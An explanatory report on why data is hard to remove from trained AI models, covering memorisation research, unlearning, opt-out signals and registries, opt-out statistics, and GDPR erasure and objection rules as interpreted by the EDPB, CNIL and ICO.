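# Handling accumulating opt-out and takedown requests against trained AI models

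## Why is it hard to take something out of a trained model?

A removal request is a demand that an AI developer remove a person's data or a creative work from a dataset, a model or a product's output. Illustrators, novelists, publishers, film studios and private individuals make such requests. Most requests concern generative AI programs, such as the chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion, which produce new text or pictures after training on huge amounts of material from the web.

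A trained *model* is a long list of numbers, called *weights*. Training sets these numbers, and they determine the model's output. The *system* is the product that a company builds around the model, including its interface, search tools and filters. Deleting a file from the training data after training changes neither the model nor the system. Gray and Smith (2025) make this point about models in *Technologist Roundtable*, their summary of a discussion between machine-learning researchers and data protection regulators. One successful removal isn't enough, because requests keep arriving for as long as the model is in use, and a developer may be able to carry out a remedy once but not a hundred times.

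### From web page to dataset

Suppose an illustrator posts a captioned picture of a fox in a raincoat on a portfolio site, and a choir puts its treasurer's home address on its contact page. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) traces how such material gets into CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images. The process begins with Common Crawl, a non-profit that takes snapshots of the web. CommonPool's curators went through the snapshots from 2014 to 2022 and extracted the link to each image and its alt text, the description that web designers attach for blind readers. They downloaded and filtered the images but published only a table of links and captions. Anyone who wants the pictures runs a script that downloads each one again from its original link.

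The illustrator can't know where all the copies of the fox are. Taking it off the portfolio site breaks the link for later users (21.4% of links failed when Hong and colleagues ran the script on a sample in April 2025), but it doesn't remove the copies on other people's disks. Hugging Face, the platform that distributes the table, has counted 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and its smaller related datasets. Dataset curators may also disclaim responsibility. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, an older dataset of the same design, which Stable Diffusion's developers used, one of its makers replied that the hosting website was responsible, since the curators "are not hosting any of these images".

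The treasurer's address usually appears in text collections, which developers also build by filtering Common Crawl, and sometimes inside a picture. In a sample of 12.8 million CommonPool items, 0.1% of the total, detection software flagged possible addresses in about 370,000 captions and in text within 1.4 million images, though many of these were false alarms. The treasurer may never have seen the contact page. In privacy law, the treasurer is the *data subject*, the person the data are about, and someone else has often uploaded the data. The illustrator, by contrast, made the fox and normally owns its copyright.

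### From dataset to weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In training, a program runs the model on a passage, such as "the treasurer lives at 14 Mill Lane", and computes a single error figure, the *loss*, which is higher when the model gave less probability to the tokens that actually came next. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It replaces the weights w with w − η∇L, where L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is a small step size. The program repeats this step many times, each time on a new batch of passages.

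Image generators learn from a different exercise, but with the same kind of weight adjustment. The program adds random noise to the fox picture, gives the model the noisy version and the caption, and adjusts the weights so that the model better predicts the clean picture. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and a user's prompt and removes the noise in stages.

This procedure doesn't store the fox or the address as a separate entry that someone could look up and delete. Each step adjusts a vast number of weights at once, based on a whole batch of items. The next step starts from wherever the last one ended, so the effect of the choir's page depends on everything that came before it and alters the effect of everything after. That leaves no fixed quantity to subtract. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) builds its argument on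 the fact that a model is not a database and no method cleanly locates and deletes one training example in the weights.

A model also appears too small to store more than a tiny fraction of its training text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so the models must have stored whatever they got right. The models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. The paper mentions a larger model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. If the figure holds at that size, the model can store some 3.6 gigabytes, about one part in two thousand of its training text. That is 0.002 bits per token, while a house number alone takes several bits. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text with every duplicate removed, those with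 large enough datasets reproduced training passages no more often than passages they had never trained on.

### Why some items are memorised anyway

That average is misleading because models do not spread their storage evenly. *Memorisation* means storing training material in the weights in a way that lets the model reproduce it. *Extraction* means getting memorised material out of a model by querying it.

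The best evidence on what determines whether a model retains an item comes from a controlled experiment. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of language models on the same web text and added extra passages (book extracts, made-up biographies and test questions) to the training data of one model in each pair. They inserted each passage 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random. More repeats led to more memorisation. Models with 8 billion weights needed fewer repeats than models with 1 billion, and a larger training set weakened the effect. Passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded from the finished model. When a biography was repeated 16 times, an attacker who already knew most of the person's details could extract the missing one from an 8-billion-weight model with nearly 100% accuracy. Accuracy was considerably lower when the attacker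 knew only the name.

By this measure, the risk to the treasurer is small if the details appear on one contact page and much larger if twenty online directories copy it. Wei and colleagues also recovered personal details from a model trained on paraphrased biographies, so different wording is no protection. Developers remove duplicates before training, and the review *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) cites a tenfold difference in memorised output between models trained with and without that cleaning. Near-duplicates are harder to catch, and according to *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025), they account for most of what models memorise from large collections.

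Models seldom memorise text that appears rarely in their training data. But a model cannot work out an unusual string from general patterns, so it can only reduce the loss on that string by storing it. One researcher at Gray and Smith's roundtable named novelty, alongside repetition, as a cause of memorisation. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) checked the output of open models against their complete training data. When a model called Comma was given no prompt, 6.6% of its texts contained a run of 50 or more tokens that occurs exactly once in its training collection. An illustrator or a treasurer therefore cannot assume that appearing only once protects them from being memorised.

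Image generators behave similarly. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that the training loss favours copying, because a sufficiently powerful generator that minimised it perfectly would produce only its training pictures. The puzzle is why well-trained generators mostly do not. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) shows mathematically that if the loss on one caption and its picture is low enough, that caption can lead the model to the stored picture at the first stage of noise removal. Someone who types the illustrator's own caption is therefore far more likely to get the fox back than someone who asks for "a fox in the rain". A model can also copy only the foreground or background of a picture. The examples in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) include outputs that closely resemble artists' work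 for games and other media.

Developers can reduce memorization in advance. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open language model of the same name, describes a loss that skips selected tokens so that the model never trains on an unbroken passage. Word-for-word recall stayed at the baseline level even for texts repeated 128 times during training. The method has to be in place before training starts, so it can't help with a model that already exists.

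### From weights to answer

A model may never output a text it has memorised, so failing to extract the text does not show that the weights are free of it. Barmina and colleagues found runs of 50 or more training tokens in under 1% of outputs when they prompted with everyday sentences, and in 9 to 14% when they used the opening of a training document. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared the probability that a model gives to training passages with the probability it gives to similar passages it cannot have trained on. For some books, a passage with a probability of about 1 in 10²⁷ still stood out as memorised, though no one could query the model often enough to see it appear.

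A model can also complete a passage correctly without having memorised it. In the same comparison, one open model gave correct ten-token completions for unfamiliar Wikipedia passages about 24% as often as for passages from its training data. An address is about that long, so a correct address is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems, even if a house number is harder to guess than the end of an encyclopedia sentence.

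Many chatbots search the web while composing an answer, so they can give a user an address from a live page even if it was never in the model's weights. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) describes a test of the chatbot Grok, published by the technology site Futurism in December 2025, that used the names of 33 private people. Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least ten. Seven other prompts returned former addresses, four returned workplaces, and a dozen produced details of the wrong person. It is impossible to tell from those answers alone whether the addresses came from the weights or from a page the system had just fetched. *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (Radar Digital, November 2026) describes a similar uncertainty. A Spanish engineer received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months because the two chatbots had given out a private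 number as that of pharmacies and other businesses, and the source of the error was still under investigation. The source matters to the developer because retraining the model would not stop a search tool from finding the number again.

### Who asks, and for what

A developer can act on a removal request by changing the dataset, the weights or the system's outputs, and the right choice depends on what the requester wants.

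Artists and other creators typically want no future use of their work, and many also want an end to imitations of their style. They usually use an *opt-out*, a statement that a work or a person's data may not be used for training, which usually affects only future training. Data subjects such as the treasurer want no copy of their data stored and, more urgently, none of it to appear in outputs. They send an *erasure request*, a demand under data protection law that the developer delete personal data. Corporate rights holders, such as publishers and studios, act for whole catalogues and mostly want no outputs that reproduce their works. They send a *takedown request*, a demand that copies or outputs of a work be made unavailable. These groups overlap, since a novelist, for example, can also be a data subject.

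Requests also differ in breadth. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes removing particular texts from removing everything a model has learned about a person or a book. The second is much harder because knowledge about one person is entangled with knowledge about others. Removing a style is harder still, since no file contains it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator that can draw Mickey Mouse even though its training data included him only in people's personal photographs.

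Developers have four main responses:

- *Prospective exclusion* drops the data from all future training runs and leaves existing models unchanged.
- *Retraining* means training again without the data, either from scratch or from a checkpoint, a saved intermediate state of the weights, that predates the data.
- *Approximate unlearning* alters an existing model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. Researchers call the data to be removed the *forget set* and the data whose effect they want to keep the *retain set*.
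- An *output filter* is a check outside the weights that blocks or alters certain answers.

Only retraining without the data guarantees that the data had no influence on the weights, and even a retrained model may output the information that was removed. Gray and Smith give the example of two sentences, one placing Lucy at John's house on Saturday and the other placing John's house in Washington. A model can combine them to infer that Lucy was in Washington on Saturday, even if no document states it. A filter acts on outputs and leaves the data in the model. To recognise the treasurer's address, the system also needs some record of it in each of the many ways people write an address. The researchers at the July 2025 roundtable agreed that most developers nonetheless relied on filters, and that neither retraining nor approximate unlearning was yet routinely used for removals.

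### Why the number of requests matters

Requests arrive every day, but developers train each model in a separate run on a fixed dataset. If the illustrator writes a week after a run has begun, the fox will stay in that model unless the developer does more than exclude it from the next one. Thousands of people may be in the same position. Bogen and colleagues consider collecting requests and honouring them together in one retraining, but note that a developer might still have to retrain the same model many times. Gray and Smith also note that removing a large batch of data may damage abilities that nobody asked to remove, and that as a family of models matures, its developer may update an existing base model instead of retraining from scratch.

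An update of that kind keeps much of the old material, so a new name or version number doesn't show that earlier data are gone. Barmina and colleagues compared Comma with a Danish model that other developers built by training Comma further on a mixture that included some of its original data. When prompted with the openings of documents from Comma's training collection, Comma reproduced long passages from that collection in 13.6% of its outputs, and the Danish model did so in 11.4%.

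Old versions of a model also stay in use, inside other companies' products and, where the developer has published the weights, on computers the developer does not control. Corrections can be slow even when nobody disputes the need for them. LAION withdrew its LAION-5B dataset in December 2023, after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and released a version without the known links to such material in August 2024. The new release did not change the weights of models already trained on the earlier version.

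## How are removal requests made, matched to data and counted?

Before acting on a removal request, a developer has to work out which data the request covers and whether the requester has any say over that data. The developer also has to record its decision, so that the next web crawl doesn't bring the same item back, and tell others who hold the dataset. The best-documented example of this process comes from The Stack, a public collection of source code for training language models. BigCode, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, released the first version in 2022.

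### One request, step by step

BigCode's user guide, *Datasets*, describes how programmers can have their code removed from The Stack, a dataset of code from GitHub. They first search for their code with a tool called "Am I in The Stack?". If they find it, they open an issue, a public message on GitHub, listing the repositories (project folders) to remove. BigCode checks that the requester owns the repositories, stores the request with pointers to the code, and omits the code from the next release. It planned a release every three months but warned that the volume of requests might change the schedule.

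The ownership check in BigCode's form is easy when one person wrote everything in a repository. When several people contributed, the form can establish who controls the repository but can't resolve a disagreement among them about removing it. In July 2026, a contributor to the NixOS operating system asked in a forum thread titled *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"* for the project's repositories to be removed from the dataset. The contributor had no authority to file the request for the organisation, and other members disagreed with it. One of them wanted AI models to train on the code so that they would get better at working with NixOS.

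People who want personal data removed have to prove who they are, which can mean sending the company more personal data. According to the Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), Meta's objection form for data from outside its platforms requires "more detailed information and supporting documents". European data protection law regulates when a company may ask for such proof.

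Programmers can miss their own files even with a search tool. BigCode's *Dataset Card for The Stack* reports that roughly 40% of the permissively licensed files were duplicates or near-duplicates. When the same file sat in several repositories, the dataset names only the first repository in alphabetical order, so a programmer's file may be listed under someone else's name. Forks, which are copies of a whole repository under another account, cause the same problem. A member of the NixOS forum asked what happens to forks after an opt-out, and nobody in the thread knew.

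The last step is to pass removals on to people who already have the data. Everyone who downloads The Stack must agree to replace their copy with the newest permitted version. But version 1.2 honoured requests made up to 9 February 2023, and the next release in that series, version 1.3, honoured those made before 29 July 2026, a gap of more than three years between cutoffs. In the meantime, BigCode had started a second series. In *Legal issue(s)*, a programmer who posts as arborelia complained that the search tool showed their code was gone from version 2.1, but Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1, and BigCode had trained its StarCoder2 model on that older version. This is one person's account, but the terms of use would allow the same thing to happen to anyone, because they require users to update the dataset and don't mention retraining models.

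Many downstream users of Common Crawl did not know about the opt-out requests it had received, so in September 2025 Common Crawl (2025) published a list of every legal request. Developers can consult the list, but they still have to find the listed publishers' pages in the data they downloaded earlier.

### How a request points to its object

Few datasets have a search tool, and most creators never file an individual request, relying instead on signals that crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, are supposed to read. Barbara Rasin, in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, divides these signals into location-based ones, which cover a web address, and unit-based ones, which are attached to a single work.

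The most common location-based signal is robots.txt, a text file on a website that lists crawlers by name and marks the pages each should avoid. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, checks these files at about 500 publishers. Its *AI preferences and opt-out signals* shows that 38.1% block GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, and 41.3% block Common Crawl's. About half (50.9%) block none of the 63 crawlers on IPTC's list, while 24.2% block more than twenty. Publishers that block crawlers tend to block several companies' rather than choose between them. For example, 86% of the sites that block GPTBot also block Anthropic's ClaudeBot.

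The illustrator from the previous section could add a robots.txt file to the portfolio site, but the treasurer would have to persuade whoever runs the choir's contact page to add one. Even the illustrator's file may have no effect, as Spawning, a start-up that collects opt-outs from artists, explains in *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping*. If a blog displays the fox by linking to the portfolio site, a dataset curator can take the link from the blog without ever reading the portfolio's robots.txt. Checking the file for each of a billion links afterwards would, according to Spawning, take a great deal of time and computing.

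Unit-based signals are notes inside the file, or *metadata*. A photographer can fill in a field that forbids data mining, or attach a signed record of the picture's origin under a standard called C2PA. The note stays with the picture only until someone removes it. Ed Newton-Rex (2024), a composer and former Stability AI executive, writes in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* that X, for example, strips the metadata from images when users share them. Rasin adds that metadata doesn't work for text, which people copy without the file around it.

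Bitkom's *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026) reviews seven alternatives to robots.txt and finds little use of any of them. TDM is text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, which EU copyright law permits unless the rights holder has objected. Fewer than 50 images carried a signed C2PA opt-out, and under 3% of sites used TDMRep, a protocol designed for the EU rule. Bitkom is a German trade association whose members include nearly all the global technology companies, and they would gain from having only one signal to obey. But IPTC's own count of TDMRep use is just as low. It found the site-wide TDMRep file at nine publishers, and only 4% of the sites that blocked GPTBot had one. A developer that checks only one kind of signal will therefore miss many of the objections publishers have made through another.

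A registry is a central list of works whose owners refuse training. Spawning's Do Not Train registry lets artists search the LAION image collection and mark their own pictures, and developers can check their datasets against the registry. It identifies each image by its web address, so a copy of the same image at another address needs its own entry. Bitkom also objects that the registry has had downtime and that anyone could register somebody else's work. Spawning says it reviewed each copyright claim by hand, which may have been feasible for the early requests but would be hard to keep up for millions.

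Company forms leave requesters to identify their own data. In 2023 the journalist Kate Knibbs reported in *WIRED* on artists who had tried to use Meta's data deletion form. Pixel Envy's *Meta Says There Is No Way for Users to Opt Out* quotes her account that Meta wanted evidence that its models had trained on a person's work, but had not disclosed its training data. The artists had to search for prompts that would make the model produce details of their work. Such a search can fail even when the model has memorised the work. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a Meta spokesperson told *WIRED* that there was "some confusion about what that form is" and that the company offered no opt-out from training on data from its own services.

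European users have since gained a way to object, but the Hamburg authority notes that if a photograph of someone is on another person's account, only the account holder's objection keeps it out of training. A study reported by the news site PPC Land in July 2026 counted eight separate actions to opt out on Facebook or Instagram. A 2026 guide by Redact, which sells data-deletion software, found that Meta's form for data from elsewhere on the web accepted only complaints about personal information in an AI's answer and had no option to delete anything.

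Some opt-outs have nothing to do with training. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged Instagram users to opt out of Meta's image generator over the use of people's likenesses in new pictures. Someone who changed that setting might reasonably believe they had also withdrawn their photographs from training.

The EU's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, which should make requests easier to target. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the summary must list the top 10% of the web domains the developer scraped. This helps a newspaper more than an illustrator whose small portfolio site is unlikely to be listed. The Commission recommends that developers answer rights holders who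 ask about a particular domain, but doesn't require it.

### Copies, excerpts and namesakes

All these channels are most effective when a work exists in one place, but Newton-Rex argues that it almost never does. He says his own music has appeared on streaming services, social networks and sheet-music sites, and in other people's recordings and licensed productions. He considers opting all of it out "all but impossible".

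The main technical solution is the *content fingerprint*, a short code that a program computes from the work itself, so matching doesn't depend on a label that someone could strip off. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *TDM registry* describes a study for the European Commission that proposes a registry built on one such code, the International Standard Content Code. A rights holder would compute the code for a work, create an entry and declare the opt-out. A developer would compute the code for a file it had obtained and look for a match. Similar files have similar codes, so the check can recognise a picture after compression, cropping or a change of format. The rights holder could later change the declaration for every copy at once by editing the entry.

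It is hard to decide how similar two codes must be to count as a match. A strict threshold misses a heavily cropped copy of the fox image, while a loose one also blocks other people's fox images. Bitkom calls the code prone to false matches and warns that even small error rates produce many errors at web scale. For illustration, a false-match rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly exclude 1.28 million of CommonPool's 12.8 billion images. The Kluwer post is more optimistic about the technology, but neither source gives a measured error rate for a collection of that size.

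Works contained in other works are even harder to match. A song recording contains a composition and lyrics, a film contains dialogue, and a screenshot can contain a whole newspaper article. Newton-Rex says automatic recognition can't reliably find such parts. The owner of the larger work may also have agreed to training even though the owner of the part has not.

Matching personal data is a different problem, because more than one person can have the same name. Suppose the treasurer shares a name with a dentist in another town. If the developer removes every passage with that name, it also deletes the dentist's data. If it removes only passages with both the name and the Mill Lane address, it misses a page that identifies the treasurer by name and choir. The developer can ask for more details to tell the two people apart, but it then holds a fuller record of the treasurer than before, and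 has to keep some of it to recognise the same data in the next crawl.

### What the numbers count

The largest published figure is the 80 million images that artists removed from the training data for Stable Diffusion 3, about 3% of the more than two billion images in the dataset (The Decoder, *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*). Spawning announced in December 2022 that Stability AI, the model's developer, would take artists' opt-outs into account, and artists had until 3 March 2023 to register.

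Hardly any of the 80 million opt-outs came from artists acting for themselves. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) attributes more than 79 million to platforms such as ArtStation and large rights holders such as Shutterstock. Some of these platforms opted images out by default. Just over 40,000 opt-outs, or about one in 2,000, came directly through Spawning's website. The Decoder calls these requests and Open Future calls them artworks, so the number of artists behind them is unclear and may be much smaller. Spawning later announced, in *In the EU, Opt-outs Are the Way Forward*, that Stable Diffusion 3 and another Stability AI model had been trained without the registered images.

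The 80 million figure determines how much data will be missing from the developer's next training run. The work of processing requests depends more on how many separate claims someone has to check. A single agreement with a picture agency can cover millions of images, while each of 40,000 direct requests needs its own check.

Opt-out counts for The Stack are small but seem to have grown. The Turing Way, a handbook on data science, reports that 44 people had opted out when BigCode prepared the training data for its first StarCoder model. In a Hugging Face discussion called *Opt-out form*, a user counted more than 1,700 requests on GitHub and added that the earliest did not appear to have taken effect. The comment is undated, and one person can file several requests, so the two numbers don't give a rate of growth. The dataset has also grown much larger, and the newsletter article *Fresh Data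 for Coding Models* puts its third version, which Hugging Face released in 2026, at 224 million repositories before filtering.

Commercial developers disclose even less. Newton-Rex writes that companies running opt-outs generally don't publish how many people use them, and the exceptions he cites show low take-up. When the music library AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal with Stability AI, 10% did. Without regular figures from the large developers, outsiders can't tell how quickly requests are accumulating or how many are still waiting.

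### Attempts at a common signal

Standards bodies are trying to replace this collection of signals with something developers can process automatically. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on AI preferences in January 2025 and hoped to finish by that autumn. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) attributes the missed deadline to objections in the final round of comments that AI is a technique rather than a purpose. Search engines use AI throughout, so a publisher who refused "AI" might also disappear from search results. The editors redrafted the vocabulary around purposes, and the group's chairs moved the target date to August 2026.

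*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) has only two categories in its draft of 19 August 2026, one for training models that generate content and one for search that links to the original page. A publisher that wants its site to appear in search results but not be used to train a chatbot would write "train-ai=n, search=y". An earlier draft also had a category for AI-generated answers. Without that category, a publisher can't use the vocabulary to refuse live summaries by a chatbot that has just fetched the page. If two statements about the same work conflict, the stricter one normally applies. The recipient often can't tell who made a statement, so a website that reposts a picture could refuse training even though the artist allows it. The draft states that it does not yet reflect consensus in the group and does not ensure that anyone follows the preferences.

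The EU is working out which opt-out signals developers must obey. Companies that sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to following robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable protocols (Open Future, 2026). The Commission consulted on a list of those protocols from December 2025 to January 2026 and held a workshop on them in June, according to CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026).

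The study on a fingerprint registry, published in July, found the idea feasible and proposed a pilot with a central search tool linked to industry or national bodies that would handle registrations (Preiss, 2026, *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*). According to Out-Law News' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, the registry would not decide who owns a work, so false claims would need some other remedy. STM, an association of academic publishers, objects in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that the registry would be expensive and would leave open whether AI companies comply.

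### Opt-out or opt-in

Many creators reject opt-outs altogether, however good the signals become. Copyright Alliance's *Why AI Opt-Out Systems Don't Work* argues that an opt-out usually arrives too late, after training. Newton-Rex adds that developers also train models on synthetic data, which other models generate. No opt-out scheme he knows of requires developers to discard synthetic data from models that trained on an opted-out work.

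The other main complaint is about the labour of opting out. In AI as Normal Technology's *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It's not enough*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor estimated that opting out 100 million images through Spawning's tool would take artists about 1.7 million hours and cost $25 million, at one minute per image and $15 an hour. The estimate assumes that artists mark images one at a time, so bulk tools would reduce it, but it gives an idea of the cost that opt-outs shift from developers to artists.

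Newton-Rex argues that low opt-out rates reflect ignorance of the option rather than consent. He contrasts AudioSparx's 10% opt-out rate with polls in which over 90% of musicians or visual artists said AI companies should pay for training. The comparison is loose, since someone may want payment without wanting to refuse training. His better evidence comes from the teaching platform Udemy, where users were angry to discover they had missed the opt-out period.

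Some companies now use separate crawlers for AI training and search, and in IPTC's data, 38.1% of publishers block OpenAI's GPTBot but only 20.0% block its search crawler. This weakens a common objection, made by both Newton-Rex and the Copyright Alliance, that creators can't refuse training without also vanishing from search. The objection still applies where a company doesn't separate its crawlers or doesn't respect the difference.

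Defenders of opt-outs reply that the realistic alternative is worse. In the discussion of The Stack, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the dataset "a great practical middle ground" and contrasted it with companies that train on public code in secret. A programmer called this a false choice because Hugging Face could have asked permission. Spawning and Open Future argue instead that EU law already gives opt-outs a role and that the task is to make them work. In *Considerations for Opt-Out Compliance Policies by AI Model Developers*, Paul Keller (2024) looks for standards and services that would make opt-outs work at scale for different kinds of rights holder.

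A shared registry could answer much of the complaint about labour, and fingerprints could find many of the copies that robots.txt misses. Neither would help with works already in a model's weights. Asking permission first would avoid this problem, at least for future models, but developers would then have to do the matching themselves, for billions of files whose owners they can't identify. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the cost of licensing to be "astronomical". The Copyright Alliance points instead to a growing market in licences, and it would accept voluntary opt-out notices if developers who ignored them faced higher damages. The two sides therefore differ mainly over works whose owners have said nothing, which in Stable Diffusion's case meant more than 95% of the images.

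## What does data protection law require once a model is trained?

Suppose a chatbot gives out the choir treasurer's home address, and the treasurer sends its developer an erasure request. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) determines how the developer must respond, and the UK kept a nearly identical law after leaving the EU. The GDPR places its duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Processing includes storage. The regulation took effect in 2018 and doesn't mention AI, so regulators have had to work out how rights over stored records apply to a model's weights.

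### Do the weights contain personal data?

Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Someone is identifiable if any party, including the controller, could identify them by means that party is reasonably likely to use. If the weights contain no personal data, the treasurer can still ask the developer to delete the address from its dataset and keep it out of the chatbot's answers, but has no rights over the model itself.

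In a discussion paper of July 2024, the Hamburg data protection authority argued that storing a language model is not processing personal data, so people's rights apply only to the system's inputs and outputs. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and keeps only statistical relations between them, that a token such as "Mill" identifies nobody, and that no entry in the weights ties it to a particular person. The authority also doubted that extraction attacks always count as means someone is reasonably likely to use, since they can take a great deal of effort.

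Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises many of the large technology companies in the EU, put the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the national regulators. The DPC's *Irish Data Protection Commission welcomes EDPB opinion* says the challenges were EU-wide and needed a harmonised approach. In December 2024, the EDPB held in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract training data about a person directly from the model, and very unlikely that a user could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. The developer has to show this with evidence, and regulators assess each model separately.

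Research on memorisation supports the EDPB's position. Like a model, a compressed file contains no readable sentences, but a program can restore the text from it. Wei and colleagues recovered missing details from repeated biographies with nearly perfect accuracy. The French regulator, CNIL, concludes in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) that large language models trained on public sources generally aren't anonymous. This doesn't prove that any particular model has memorised the treasurer's address, because a model can fail the anonymity test by reproducing other people's data.

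What counts as personal data may still change. According to IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from Malta's regulator, the EDPB adopted guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026 that take account of *EDPS v SRB*, a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The court accepted that the same coded data can be personal for an organisation that can identify the people concerned but not for one that can't. A company that only runs someone else's model might use that reasoning to argue that the weights aren't personal data in its hands, though the argument would be weak if an ordinary prompt produces the address.

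### Finding one person

The developer next has to find the treasurer's data. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller with no need to identify people doesn't have to collect or keep extra information just to comply with the regulation. If it can show that it can't identify the requester, the rights in Articles 15 to 20, including erasure, don't apply unless the requester supplies details that make identification possible. That exception doesn't cover the right to object in Article 21, but under Article 12, a controller can also refuse an objection if it shows that it can't identify the person.

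For a training dataset, CNIL suggests that the developer ask for the web address of the page containing the data. The treasurer would send a link to the choir's contact page, and the developer would look it up in an index of the pages it had scraped. CNIL suggests such an index but doesn't require it. The developer may demand proof that the data belong to the requester only if it has reasonable doubts, and it may use the additional details only to handle the request. CNIL also doesn't expect a developer that can't identify people to keep its training data in case someone makes a request later. Discarding the data protects privacy, but the developer then can't remove the requester's data and retrain the model on the rest.

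Finding a person's data in the weights is harder, and CNIL accepts that developers generally can't locate everything a model has memorised about someone without that person's help. It recommends that developers first look for the person in the training data, if they still have it, and then test the model with carefully chosen prompts. They can also use membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given record was in the training data. A developer may ask the requester for the prompts that reveal the data, which is similar to what artists complained about in Meta's form. Failed prompts can't rule out memorisation, so CNIL recommends that the developer tell the requester when it remains possible.

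A prompt that returns the address can also mislead, because the model may have guessed it or the chatbot may have found it with a search tool. Some systems also use a separate collection of documents, called a knowledge base, when composing an answer. The operator can delete an entry from it, as from any database. CNIL warns that if another company added the knowledge base, the treasurer has to write to that company instead.

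Technology trade bodies drew a bolder conclusion from Article 11 when they responded to a 2024 consultation by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), arguing that if a developer can't tell whom the data in a model relate to, the data aren't personal. ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* warns developers against using the article to avoid their obligations. Developers must assess case by case whether they can identify people, and must give people easy ways to supply more information. The trade bodies' argument is also hard to reconcile with the definition in Article 4, which counts identification by anyone else as well as by the controller. For example, a neighbour who reads the treasurer's name and address in a chatbot's answer knows whom they concern.

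### Objection and erasure

The treasurer's rights depend partly on the developer's legal basis for using the data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, a draft adopted for consultation in July 2026, treats consent as mostly impractical for scraped data because developers have no contact with the people involved. Private developers usually rely on *legitimate interest* under Article 6(1)(f). They must have a lawful and clearly defined interest, they must need the personal data to pursue it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

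Anyone whose data a developer uses on this basis may object under Article 21, for reasons relating to their own situation. The treasurer, for example, might cite unwanted visitors. The developer must then stop using the data unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override the treasurer's interests. Only an objection to direct marketing succeeds automatically.

Article 17 gives people a right to erasure in a limited set of cases. The most relevant to a trained model are a successful objection, withdrawn consent, data the controller no longer needs, and unlawful processing. Exceptions include freedom of expression and information, legal claims, and research that erasure would seriously impair. None is based on the cost of erasure. Article 12 also lets controllers refuse "manifestly unfounded or excessive" requests, especially repetitive ones, but it applies to each person's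 requests separately, so single requests from ten thousand people don't count as repetitive.

CNIL reasons that erasure largely follows from a successful objection, and that the cost of changing a model can be part of a developer's compelling grounds for refusing an objection. ICO likewise accepts that the right to erasure doesn't apply where a developer relying on legitimate interest still has an overriding interest in continuing the processing. This reasoning doesn't cover unlawful processing, which is an independent ground for erasure and for which Article 17 provides no balancing test. A developer that had no right to use someone's medical record therefore can't refuse to erase it because of the cost of a training run.

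### CNIL's proportionality test

CNIL's guidance, dated 5 January 2026, is the most detailed account of how a regulator would weigh such a request. The regulator would weigh the sensitivity of the data and the harm their disclosure could do against the developer's freedom to conduct its business. The harm includes that from false statements, such as output that describes a living person as dead or accuses someone of a crime. How much a remedy would restrict the developer's freedom depends on whether it is feasible, how much computing, staff and money it would require, and what environmental damage it would cause.

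CNIL's guidance gives two examples with opposite results. In one, a public figure asks for erasure from a large language model that gives users accurate information about the functions of public figures. Retraining would be very expensive, and CNIL says the developer may in principle refuse. In the other, a company has trained a model on real insurance cases and kept it non-anonymous because anonymity would have hurt its performance. A claimant who had not objected to being in the training data discovers that certain questions make the model reveal the financial settlement of their claim. The developer must in principle offer a solution.

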